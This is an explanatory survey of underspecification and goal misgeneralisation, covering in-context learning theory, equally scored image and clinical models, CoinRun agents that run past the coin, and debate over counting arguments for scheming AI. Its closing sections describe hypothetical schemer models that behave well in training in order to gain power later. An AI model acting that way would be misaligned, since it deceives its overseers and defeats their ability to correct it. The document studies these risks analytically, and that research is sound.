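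### Unfamiliar instructions and missing tasks

In their model, training draws a task, then an instruction from that task's distribution, and then demonstrations of the task. Two things can go wrong at test time. Training may include the task $t^*$ but never pair it with the instruction $i$, so $p(i \mid t^*) = 0$. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to ask for a reply, while the word mostly means "undo" in a language model's coding data. Or the task itself may have probability zero in training, and then no number of demonstrations can raise its posterior above zero.

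A prompt can be within the support of the training distribution even if training never paired its instruction with its task. Suppose the training tasks are addition, always marked +, and multiplication, always marked ×. A test prompt lists sums but marks them with a different symbol.

| Symbol in the test prompt | Do training demonstrations contain errors? | Can training produce the prompt? | Optimal answer to the query |
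|---|---|---|---|
| × | Sometimes | Yes | Fixed: multiply |
| × | Never | Not once a sum differs from the product | Free |
| A symbol used with neither task | Sometimes or never | No | Free |

In the first row, the prompt could be a multiplication prompt in which nearly every demonstration is wrong by chance. That is extremely unlikely, but an addition prompt with × has zero probability, so Bayes' rule gives multiplication all the weight, however many sums the prompt contains. The optimal answer is therefore fixed and wrong, like the forecast for the coin with a 0.95 probability of heads.

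### Growing evidence against a fixed cost

Some demonstrations narrow down the task more than others. Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only the second. When Tong and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3-235B to match countries with sports, its accuracy was 60% with eight demonstrations that pointed to one rule and 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

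The average evidence from a demonstration is a KL divergence between tasks. In one controlled test, the tasks are addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17 (numbers start again from 0 after 16), and each demonstration shows the correct answer with probability 0.95. When the three tasks give different answers, a demonstration of addition adds an average of 5.41 nats to the log odds of addition over either other task. When both inputs are 0, all three tasks give 0, so the demonstration adds nothing.

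An unfamiliar instruction adds one fixed term to the log odds, its cost $c$. Repeating the same instruction before every demonstration does not increase the cost, because the model treats the copies as a single choice. For a large enough number of demonstrations $N$, the main theorem bounds the error by

$$\text{error} \le \beta\, e^{\,c - \alpha N},$$

where $\alpha$ is half the average evidence per demonstration against the closest competitor, and $\beta$ collects terms that do not depend on $N$, such as the prior odds. The halving leaves room for unlucky demonstrations. An instruction that favours the wrong task by a factor of a million costs 13.8 nats, so on average three demonstrations worth 5.41 nats each outweigh it. If only one demonstration in four distinguishes the tasks, it takes eleven.

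The theorem requires a value for $c$, which training doesn't determine for an off-support prompt, so Tong and colleagues choose an extension. A network receives each word or symbol as a list of numbers, its embedding, so a straight line of embeddings connects a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. The extension starts from the known log odds at the familiar end and follows a smooth, transformer-like scoring function along this line. Tong and colleagues state that the training distribution does not identify the resulting value, but that any finite value would give the same exponential rate, because a term that grows with $N$ eventually outweighs any constant.

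The theorem shows that demonstrations outweigh the instruction if the penalty is finite, but it cannot show that a particular network assigns a finite penalty to an unfamiliar instruction. In the first row of the table, Bayes' rule makes the penalty infinite. A network that inferred from the demonstrations that × meant addition would depart from the training optimum, as the regression transformers did when they answered well on new tasks.

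For a real network, the bound has a second term, the gap between the network and the extended Bayesian predictor. This gap can matter even for familiar tasks. After eight fully informative demonstrations in the modulo-17 test, the exact posterior gives the two wrong tasks a combined probability of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. Transformers trained to identify the task from the same kind of demonstrations had an average error of 6.3% after eight demonstrations and 0.28% after 64.

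### When every demonstration has a different instruction

If each demonstration comes with its own unfamiliar instruction, the total penalty from the instructions grows along with the evidence. Suppose each demonstration provides 5.41 nats of evidence and each instruction carries a penalty of 6 nats. Every additional pair then moves the log odds 0.59 nats in the wrong direction on average. If the same instruction were repeated instead, the penalty would apply only once, and two demonstrations would outweigh it.

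When instructions vary, success is still possible but no longer guaranteed. More demonstrations help if the average penalty stays below the average evidence. For example, if one demonstration in five has a typo with a 6-nat penalty and the rest share a familiar instruction, the net gain is 5.41 − 1.2 = 4.21 nats per demonstration. But if the average penalty stays above the average evidence and there are only two tasks, Tong and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the correct task goes to zero.

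Whether repeated copies of an instruction should count once depends on how training produced them. The researchers trained transformers on prompts that differed only in whether the instructions within a prompt were copies of a single draw, separate draws, or a mixture. Networks trained on separate draws responded most to additional distinct instructions, as the theory predicts, but the responses were tiny. Under the experiment's probabilities, switching from instructions that favour addition to instructions that favour subtraction should shift the log odds by 2.6 nats for each distinct instruction. The largest average shift was 0.0012 nats, so the networks had hardly learned to use the instructions.

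A test on Qwen3-235B used sums written with the wrong operator, with 1 to 50 demonstrations before a fixed query. When every demonstration used ×, the probabilities of the correct digits stabilized as demonstrations were added. When the operators varied among ×, / and −, the probabilities kept fluctuating even after many demonstrations. This fits the theory, but the test used only one query, and the researchers could not inspect Qwen's training data. Sums marked × are probably rare in that data rather than absent, which would put them within the support of the training distribution.

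### Changing one outside point

A network that makes perfect predictions for every familiar instruction can still do anything with an unfamiliar one. Tong and colleagues show this with a polynomial. Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the embeddings of the familiar instructions and $b$ a different embedding. Define

$$q(E) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\|E - a_j\|^2}{\|b - a_j\|^2}.$$

$q$ equals 0 at every familiar embedding because one of its factors is 0 there, and it equals 1 at $b$ because all of its factors are 1. Adding $A\,q(E)$ to one of the network's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, therefore leaves the predictions at all the familiar embeddings unchanged but changes the logit at $b$ by $A$, which can be any number.

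In one dimension, suppose the familiar embeddings are 0, 1 and 2 and the unfamiliar one is 4. Then

$$q(E) = \frac{E^2 (E-1)^2 (E-2)^2}{576}.$$

If a network gives two answers equal probability everywhere, adding $10\,q(E)$ to the first answer's logit leaves its probability at 1/2 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2 and raises it to 0.99995 for the input 4. Subtracting $10\,q(E)$ instead lowers it to 0.00005 for the input 4. The training loss is the same in all three cases. The paper claims only that smoothness and a perfect fit are not enough to determine the prediction outside the training inputs, not that a particular transformer can represent this polynomial exactly.

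### What exact agreement would settle

Continuity fixes a policy only on the closed support, but analyticity is a stronger constraint. A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series around every point of its domain, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. If two analytic functions on a connected domain agree exactly on an open region, however small, they agree on the whole domain.

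The difference between the two functions is zero on the region, so all its derivatives are zero there too. By continuity, they are also zero at the region's edge. The difference's power series around a point on the edge therefore has only zero coefficients, so the difference is also zero a little way beyond the edge. The same argument applies at each new edge, so the region of agreement extends to the whole domain.

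Many transformers are analytic functions of their input embeddings. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this holds if the network's internal non-linear functions are analytic, as the common choices GELU and tanh are. ReLU is not, because it has a kink at zero. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) proves that a real-analytic function on a connected domain can be zero only on a set with no volume, unless it is zero everywhere. So if two analytic transformers agreed exactly on any set of embeddings with positive volume, however small, they would agree on every possible embedding for prompts of the same length.

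Nikolaou and colleagues also rule out the case Müller and colleagues described, in which a network cannot tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar one. In an analytic transformer with random starting weights, any two different prompts produce different final internal states with probability one, and this holds after any finite number of ordinary gradient steps. The network therefore has the information to respond differently to the two prompts, but it may still respond similarly.

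### Why this does not help a trained language model

The identity theorem doesn't apply to a language model trained on text, because a finite vocabulary has only finitely many embeddings and so allows only finitely many prompts of a given length. These prompts correspond to a set of points with no volume, and the polynomial above is an analytic function that is zero at all of those points but not elsewhere.

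Training on continuous inputs would solve that problem but leave another, since trained networks match the optimum only approximately. In the one-dimensional example, $10\,q(E)$ never exceeds 0.0026 between 0 and 2, yet it equals 10 at the input 4. Replacing $q$ with $q^2$ lowers the largest change between 0 and 2 to less than a millionth and still gives 10 at 4. Higher powers make the agreement arbitrarily close. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves more generally that knowing an analytic function on a region to within some error, however small, gives no bound on its value at a point outside.

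A bound on the function's size limits how much it can vary away from where it is known. Suppose we know an analytic function of a complex variable to 12 digits within distance 1 of the origin, and we know that it stays below a fixed bound out to distance 100. By Trefethen's formula, this determines the function to 6 digits at distance 10 and to none at distance 100. Accuracy falls much faster in a long, narrow strip, where getting 3 correct digits at a distance of about three times the strip's width requires starting with 45,000. Tong and colleagues' proof uses a chain of overlapping discs along a line of embeddings, and they warn that the constants in their bounds can become very large.

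Numerical analysts nevertheless routinely extrapolate from inexact values, often successfully. In one example, *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025) fits a ratio of two polynomials to 50 values of the function $(2-z)^{-0.4}$ between −1 and 1. At $z = -4$, well outside the data, the fit agrees with the true function to six digits. Trefethen attributes such successes to additional assumptions about smoothness, which are often implicit in the method. Inductive bias plays the same role in a neural network and can lead to good extrapolation, as when transformers trained on strings of a's and b's kept following one rule after the prompt had broken another. But the assumptions come from the method, and the data do not confirm them outside their range.

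### Five networks at increasing distances

Tong and colleagues tested how far real networks stray from the chosen extension, using three modular-arithmetic tasks for which they could calculate the extended Bayesian predictor. They trained five transformers from different starting weights, using only familiar instructions. They then moved the instruction's embedding in a straight line away from a familiar one and compared network and predictor at 51 points. They measured the line's length in units of the typical distance between familiar instructions. They defined the gap as the largest difference between the network's and the predictor's probabilities for any answer at any of these points.

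| Distance from the familiar instruction | Average gap, 1 demonstration | Average gap, 64 demonstrations | Standard deviation across models, 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.192 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.543 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.057 |

With 64 demonstrations, the networks already differed from the predictor by 0.071 at the familiar instruction, so the unfamiliar embedding does not explain most of the gap at a distance of 0.25. At a distance of 4, the gap of 0.562 means that the networks and the predictor assign some answer probabilities that differ by 56 percentage points. At distances of 1 or more, the gap was larger with 64 demonstrations than with one.

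The results from five models show that distance matters in this setting. With 64 demonstrations, a conventional 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 0 to 0.2 at distance 0.25 and from about 0.49 to 0.63 at distance 4. Five models are too few to show that demonstrations reduce the gap near the familiar instruction, because the drop from 0.125 to 0.099 is much smaller than the variation between models. The five averages also don't bound the worst case or show what happens with other architectures or more than 64 demonstrations.

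Training does not determine the answer at these embeddings. The predictor and the network are two possible extensions of the trained behavior, so a large gap between them also does not mean that the network performed the wrong task.

A similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, a smaller language model, shows that distance alone is a crude guide. The researchers gradually moved the instruction's embeddings along a line from "Perform addition modulo 17" to the same instruction with "subtraction". The log probability of the correct sum changed 5.6 times as fast over the middle half of the line as over the first quarter, so the model was fairly stable near the familiar instruction and then switched quite abruptly.

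### Splitting a missing task into familiar steps

A missing task needs a different remedy, because Bayes' rule can never select it. Tong and colleagues suggest dividing it into steps that are themselves training tasks. For each step, the model receives demonstrations of that step and the result of the previous one. With $K$ steps and $N$ demonstrations of each, the final error is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left( \beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k \right).$$

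The first part of each term is the error in identifying the step, which shrinks with more demonstrations. The second part, $\varepsilon_k$, is the gap between the network and the Bayesian predictor, and more demonstrations may not reduce it. If $\varepsilon_k$ is 0.01, the bound is uninformative beyond 100 steps. The formula also assumes a separate call to the model for each step, with nothing else in the prompt. If the model writes all the steps in one continuous output, the additional context may change its answers, and the bound needs another term.

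The clearest test again uses arithmetic modulo 17. Training covered $x + 1$, $2x$ and $x - 3$, but not $2x - 1$, which results from applying those three in order. Five networks solved the missing task in three ways: directly from demonstrations, through the three training tasks, or through $x + 2$, $2x - 2$ and $x - 3$. The last route also gives $2x - 1$, but its first two steps were not in training.

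| Method | Error, 1 demonstration | Error, 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Three familiar steps | 45.6% | 0.8% |
| Three steps, two of them unfamiliar | 87.7% | 89.8% |

Writing out intermediate results was therefore not enough, because the steps also had to be familiar. The direct answers were slightly worse than random guessing, which would fail 94.1% of the time. Bayes' rule explains why. Because 8% of the demonstrations contained errors, the three training tasks could produce any list of demonstrations, so the optimal policy answers with some mixture of those tasks. These tasks rarely give the right answer, since $x + 1$ and $x - 3$ each agree with $2x - 1$ on only one of the 17 inputs, and $2x$ never does.

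The researchers also tried the idea on Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta that could already add numbers of up to five digits. They trained it further on 20,000 six-digit additions and then tested it on seven-digit ones. One plan for 1,234,561 + 1,323,212 separates the last digits, adds 123,456 and 132,321, multiplies by 10, and then adds 1 + 2. The other separates the leading millions and requires adding seven-digit numbers in intermediate steps. The first plan did better than answering directly, and most of its errors occurred in the final step, which combines the parts. The second did worse than answering directly, and its accuracy fell from step to step.

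This comparison is weaker evidence than the modulo-17 test. The model received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan and none for the additional operations in the second, so the result shows the benefit of practising the steps more than the benefit of dividing the problem in a particular way. Seven-digit sums may also have appeared in Llama's original training data. The researchers supplied the plan in both tests and left open how a model would find a suitable one itself.

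## Image classifiers, clinical models and game players with equal scores and different behaviour

Researchers could check a model of coin tosses against an exact optimal predictor, but nobody has one for photographs or hospital records. They can instead train the same model several times, confirm that the copies score equally well on ordinary test data, and test whether they also agree on unusual data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this with image classifiers, medical models and language models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same score on new data from the training distribution.

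They write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of these models. If $P$ is the training distribution and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance, the set is

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{R}_P(f) \leq \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{R}_P(g) + \varepsilon \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model the procedure can choose from and $\mathcal{R}_P(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ on data from $P$. If the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on other data, the training score gives no reason to pick one of them, and something as arbitrary as the random seed can decide.

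A standard epidemic model, to take a small example, has two unknowns: the daily transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The pair $\beta = 0.4$, $D = 10$ and the pair $\beta = 3.3$, $D = 1/3$ both give a rate of 0.3 and fit the same early data, but the first predicts that about 40% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 0.4%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

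A model can also fail in new conditions because the training optimum is wrong there. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict cancer in the training images, so the best-scoring model has to use it, and retraining would reproduce the defect. The policy that forecasts 0.7 for a coin with a 0.95 probability of heads fails for the same reason. If copies with equal scores have different defects, a shared optimum cannot fully explain them.

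### Fifty copies of one image classifier

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million other images, and fine-tuned 30 copies on ImageNet. They then tested both groups on photographs with heavy artificial corruption and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

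| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On the pixelated images, two standard deviations either side of the mean covers accuracies from about 15% to 24%. Accuracy on ordinary images was little help in finding the better copies, because its correlations with accuracy on the corrupted images were weak and statistically compatible with zero. On ObjectNet the extra spread was smaller, and for BiT accuracy there was somewhat predictable from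 ordinary accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

On average, two ResNet copies with equal scores gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet images, and even to 16% of the ordinary test images. Copies close to Bayes-optimal could disagree on ordinary images only where two answers are about equally likely. BiT's accuracy shows that the ResNets were at least ten percentage points short of the best possible. Models that far from the optimum can have equal average accuracy while making their mistakes on different images. So the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ are about as good as one another, which is a weaker condition than having almost no excess loss.

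### Retinal scans and kidney records

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the ordinary test set. The results for the new camera are noisier because they come from only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the difference in variation was still significant after the researchers accounted for this ($p = 0.007$). Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration (how well predicted risk matches the actual frequency of disease) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

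Their study of hospital records used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with data from 703,782 patients. Staff order some blood tests by routine, usually in the morning, and order extra ones for patients who worry them. A model can therefore estimate risk from the measurements themselves or from when and how staff took them. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, five random seeds for each of three kinds of recurrent network. The versions' scores on ordinary records ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

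The researchers then shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. When two networks differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. Yet a model trained without any time stamps did just as well on ordinary records, so a model could get the same training score with or without using the time of day.

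### Training models to disagree

Retraining with new seeds can miss some members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately search for different models by training several at once and penalising any two that respond to the same input features.

The penalty uses each model's input gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, it is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

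$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{(\nabla f_1 \cdot \nabla f_2)^2}{\|\nabla f_1\|^2\, \|\nabla f_2\|^2}.$$

The earlier model $w_1 a + w_2 b$ fits its one training example perfectly whenever its weights add up to 2, and its input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. Two copies with weights (1, 1) would get the maximum penalty of 1, while a pair with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) would get none, because each model uses an input that the other ignores. With images, models can avoid the penalty trivially by relying on different single pixels, so a second penalty keeps the gradients close to the directions in which real images vary.

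Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In training, all four pictures always agreed with the label, so any one of them was enough to predict it. In each test, only one picture matched the label and the others were random.

| Picture that matches the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight deliberately different models | Training on that test's own kind of data |
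|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Pullover or coat | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Car or truck | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training produced a model that used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit and did no better than guessing when the digit was uninformative. The four pictures in each collage are equally informative, and the paper presents them as equally valid ways to understand the task, but this small network could not use them equally well. Even with suitable training, it could classify the car-or-truck picture correctly only about 69% of the time, so a copy that used only that picture would do much worse on new training-style collages than one that used the digit. The preference for the digit therefore comes partly from the loss, but the loss does not explain why the network gave the other pictures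 no weight at all when they disagreed with the digit.

The method also worked on microscope images of tumours from several hospitals. Teney and colleagues retrained only the final layer of an existing network. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at new hospitals, while the best model from their full method reached 82.5%. They chose that model using its accuracy at the new hospitals, because accuracy at the training hospitals did not indicate which model would do well elsewhere. A small labelled sample may be enough for this choice, since accuracy on 1% of the new images correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

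### Exact ties, near-ties and too little data

Equally good coin predictors could make different predictions after a given history for three reasons: training could never produce that history (an exact tie), it was so rare that a mistake there barely raised the expected loss (a near-tie, as in the $\varepsilon/p$ bound), or the training sample happened not to contain it (too little data). The ResNets could also differ because they are well short of the optimum even on common inputs.

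| Test input | Could training have produced it? | Possible reasons why equally good models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Collage whose pictures disagree | No, by design | Exact tie |
| Retinal photograph from a new type of camera | Unclear, since its images may resemble familiar ones | Any of these |
| Heavily pixelated photograph | Probably, but rarely | Near-tie, too little data, or models short of the optimum |
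| Patient record shifted by several hours | Yes, but rarely | Near-tie, too little data, or models short of the optimum |
| Photograph of a common skin type | Yes, often | Too little data, or models short of the optimum |

The last row refers to ten copies of a skin-condition classifier. Their accuracy varied somewhat more than chance would explain on one skin type that made up a fifth of the ordinary test images ($p = 0.03$, which D'Amour and colleagues treat as exploratory). Those images were within the training distribution.

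More data from the old cameras would reduce the disagreement about the new camera's photographs if such photographs were rare in training, but might not if they had zero probability. D'Amour and colleagues kept the training data fixed, so their comparison shows that equally good copies of a model differ, but not whether they differ because the photographs were rare or because they had zero probability.

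### The coin at the end of the level

Exact ties in score are easier to build in a video game, where the designer controls which levels can occur. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns 10, the only reward in the game. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right against a wall. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place.

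In every training level, a player who reaches the coin also reaches the end, and vice versa. Every policy would have earned the same return if the designers had rewarded reaching the end instead, so no amount of training on these levels could reveal which goal they intended. A bandit player can reach the histories that follow a pull of arm B by pulling it accidentally, but a player can't reach the levels with a misplaced coin by mistake, because no sequence of button presses moves the coin.

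In the test levels, the agents generally ran past the coin to the end. They still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so they had kept their skills but appeared to pursue another goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the experiment as its example of how a model can generalise wrongly from its training.

A success rate alone would understate the problem, because a player who runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that cycled through moving right, jumping right and ducking right got it in 55.50%. They suspect the 3.63-point difference comes from the agent avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the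 right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

The agent's behaviour fits "go to the end", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and continued right. Their training method also uses a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The two outputs shared most of one network and were trained on the same rewards, but they generalised to different targets, neither of which was the coin.

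In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues considered models that search internally for actions that score well on some objective. They argued that training need not make this learned objective the same as the one the designers reward. The CoinRun results confirm that a correct reward can produce a policy that behaves as if it had another goal. A simple habit of moving right would explain these results, so they do not show that the agent contains an objective or searches for anything. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate such a process.

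*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the result. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal is very bad for the first. If training can return any capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, it can return one that pursues the second goal. The proof does not estimate how often this will happen.

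### Putting the coin elsewhere

The obvious remedy is to add training levels on which the competing rules score differently. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ignored it much less often in the test. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level. Their agent also handled coins in the rest of the level, where training had never placed one. The loss did not determine its behaviour there, so inductive bias extended the correct rule to the new positions, just as it had extended the wrong rule when the coin never moved.

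Any positive share of informative levels is enough to determine an exactly optimal policy, but a small share can leave a nearly optimal one undetermined. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work this out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for returns scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best return can therefore produce this policy whenever $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$.

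Their experiments put a mouse in a maze with cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of training levels. In a second game, where a dish usually accompanied the cheese, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to prevent the corresponding error. These fractions are large enough to suggest that near-ties in score can matter even for situations that come up regularly in training.

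Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to let an adversary choose the training levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets, and the adversary looks for levels where regret is high. The policy then minimises the worst case:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\, G(\pi; \Lambda),$$

where $G(\pi; \Lambda)$ is the expected regret of policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from $\Lambda$. Some policy is optimal on every level and so has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore falls at most $\varepsilon$ short on every distribution of levels, however rare those levels are in ordinary training. Once the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner until it learns not to.

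In practice, the adversary has to find such levels first. A version that could only replay levels from ordinary training failed when informative ones were very rare. A version that edited levels succeeded even when ordinary training contained none, but only if its edits could move the cheese. Regret is also hard to estimate. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one of the adversarial methods did worse than standard training because it underestimated how well a player could do. The guarantee also assumes that the designers can build the unusual situations and reward the right behaviour in them, but for a deployed system, nobody may have thought of the situation that matters.

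Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy closer to searching for deliberately different models. Their agent looked at 50 test levels without receiving rewards and formed two hypotheses about the goal, one corresponding to reaching the coin and the other to going to the end. An agent that pursued both got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This rose to 71.70% if a person picked the right hypothesis from two images. The algorithm is proprietary. The agent also practised on levels like those in the test, so it was no longer acting in situations that its training had never included.

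### Does the number of tied policies matter?

Some researchers argue that training will probably produce the wrong goal because wrong goals outnumber right ones. Joe Carlsmith gives one such counting argument in the report *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Very many goals could motivate this strategy, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. According to this argument, training should therefore select a schemer, other things being equal.

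Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would rule out most of what neural networks demonstrably do. Consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}.$$

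Almost all of these functions give nonsense on new sums. One chosen uniformly at random would get a new sum right with probability 1 in 19,999, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums. Training can also find bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to fit the training data almost perfectly and fail on new data. These classifiers were less than 53% accurate on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% and ended at weights quite close to those of the bad models.

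CoinRun supports part of this reply, because its results show that training does not sample evenly from all the policies with the best score. If it did, a typical trained policy would play well on every training screen but could press any button on each screen with a misplaced coin. Nearly all combinations of button presses are useless, so the policy would play badly as soon as the coin moved. The real agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level, and did so consistently across random seeds.

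But a strong bias can favour the wrong rule. One simple rule fits the addition examples, and it also gives the right answers to the new sums. At least two simple rules fit CoinRun, and gradient descent consistently found the unintended one. Belrose and Pope's evidence that networks generalise well comes mostly from tests where, as in addition, the familiar rule still holds. They also write that training only has to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". Their example is a frog that snaps at small black dots, which works as well as snapping at flies because the dots are usually flies. That is true in the frog's pond, but not necessarily in a place where most of the dots are something else.

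Someone who defends counting arguments can avoid the problem of useless button presses by counting goals instead of policies, but they then need some reason to think that training first picks a goal and then builds behaviour around it. Belrose and Pope deny that training works this way and treat a goal as a summary of behaviour. The mismatch between the CoinRun agent and its critic fits their view better than the idea of a single goal stored in the network, although the agent is far simpler than the systems Carlsmith has in mind.

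The choice of what to count also changes the answer. An undated post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. As with the point on the sphere, "random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose.

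The best answer to this comes from a commenter on the post, who argues that goals friendly to people would be a tiny share under almost any way of sampling, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author replies that the same could be said of legs. Most sets of DNA that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse might produce one without legs, but evolution produces legs easily. It is unknown whether training produces good behaviour as easily. Their positions end up fairly close, since the author accepts that counting provides some evidence and the commenter thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training. Carlsmith's preferred version of the counting argument is also modest. He argues that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid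 it. Exact ties are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they don't determine its probability, which depends on what gradient descent favours.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured these preferences directly. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. Then they gave each agent mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. Training without a second object says nothing about these choices. If they were arbitrary, knowing some of them would not help to predict others. Brown and Young instead gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

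$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The preferences also depended on the order of training. Agents kept some attraction to the first object's features even after a second stage rewarded a different object. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A preference found in one set-up may not carry over to another, even when both use small networks and mazes with coloured shapes.

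Brown and Young then predicted the agents' preferences from their training history alone. Their model represents an agent by a few numbers for how much it values each feature, and adjusts those numbers step by step to increase the agent's reward on the training task. If the features an agent already values are enough to earn the reward, there is less pressure to learn new ones. The model predicted the agents' choices well, including for types of training history not used to fit it.
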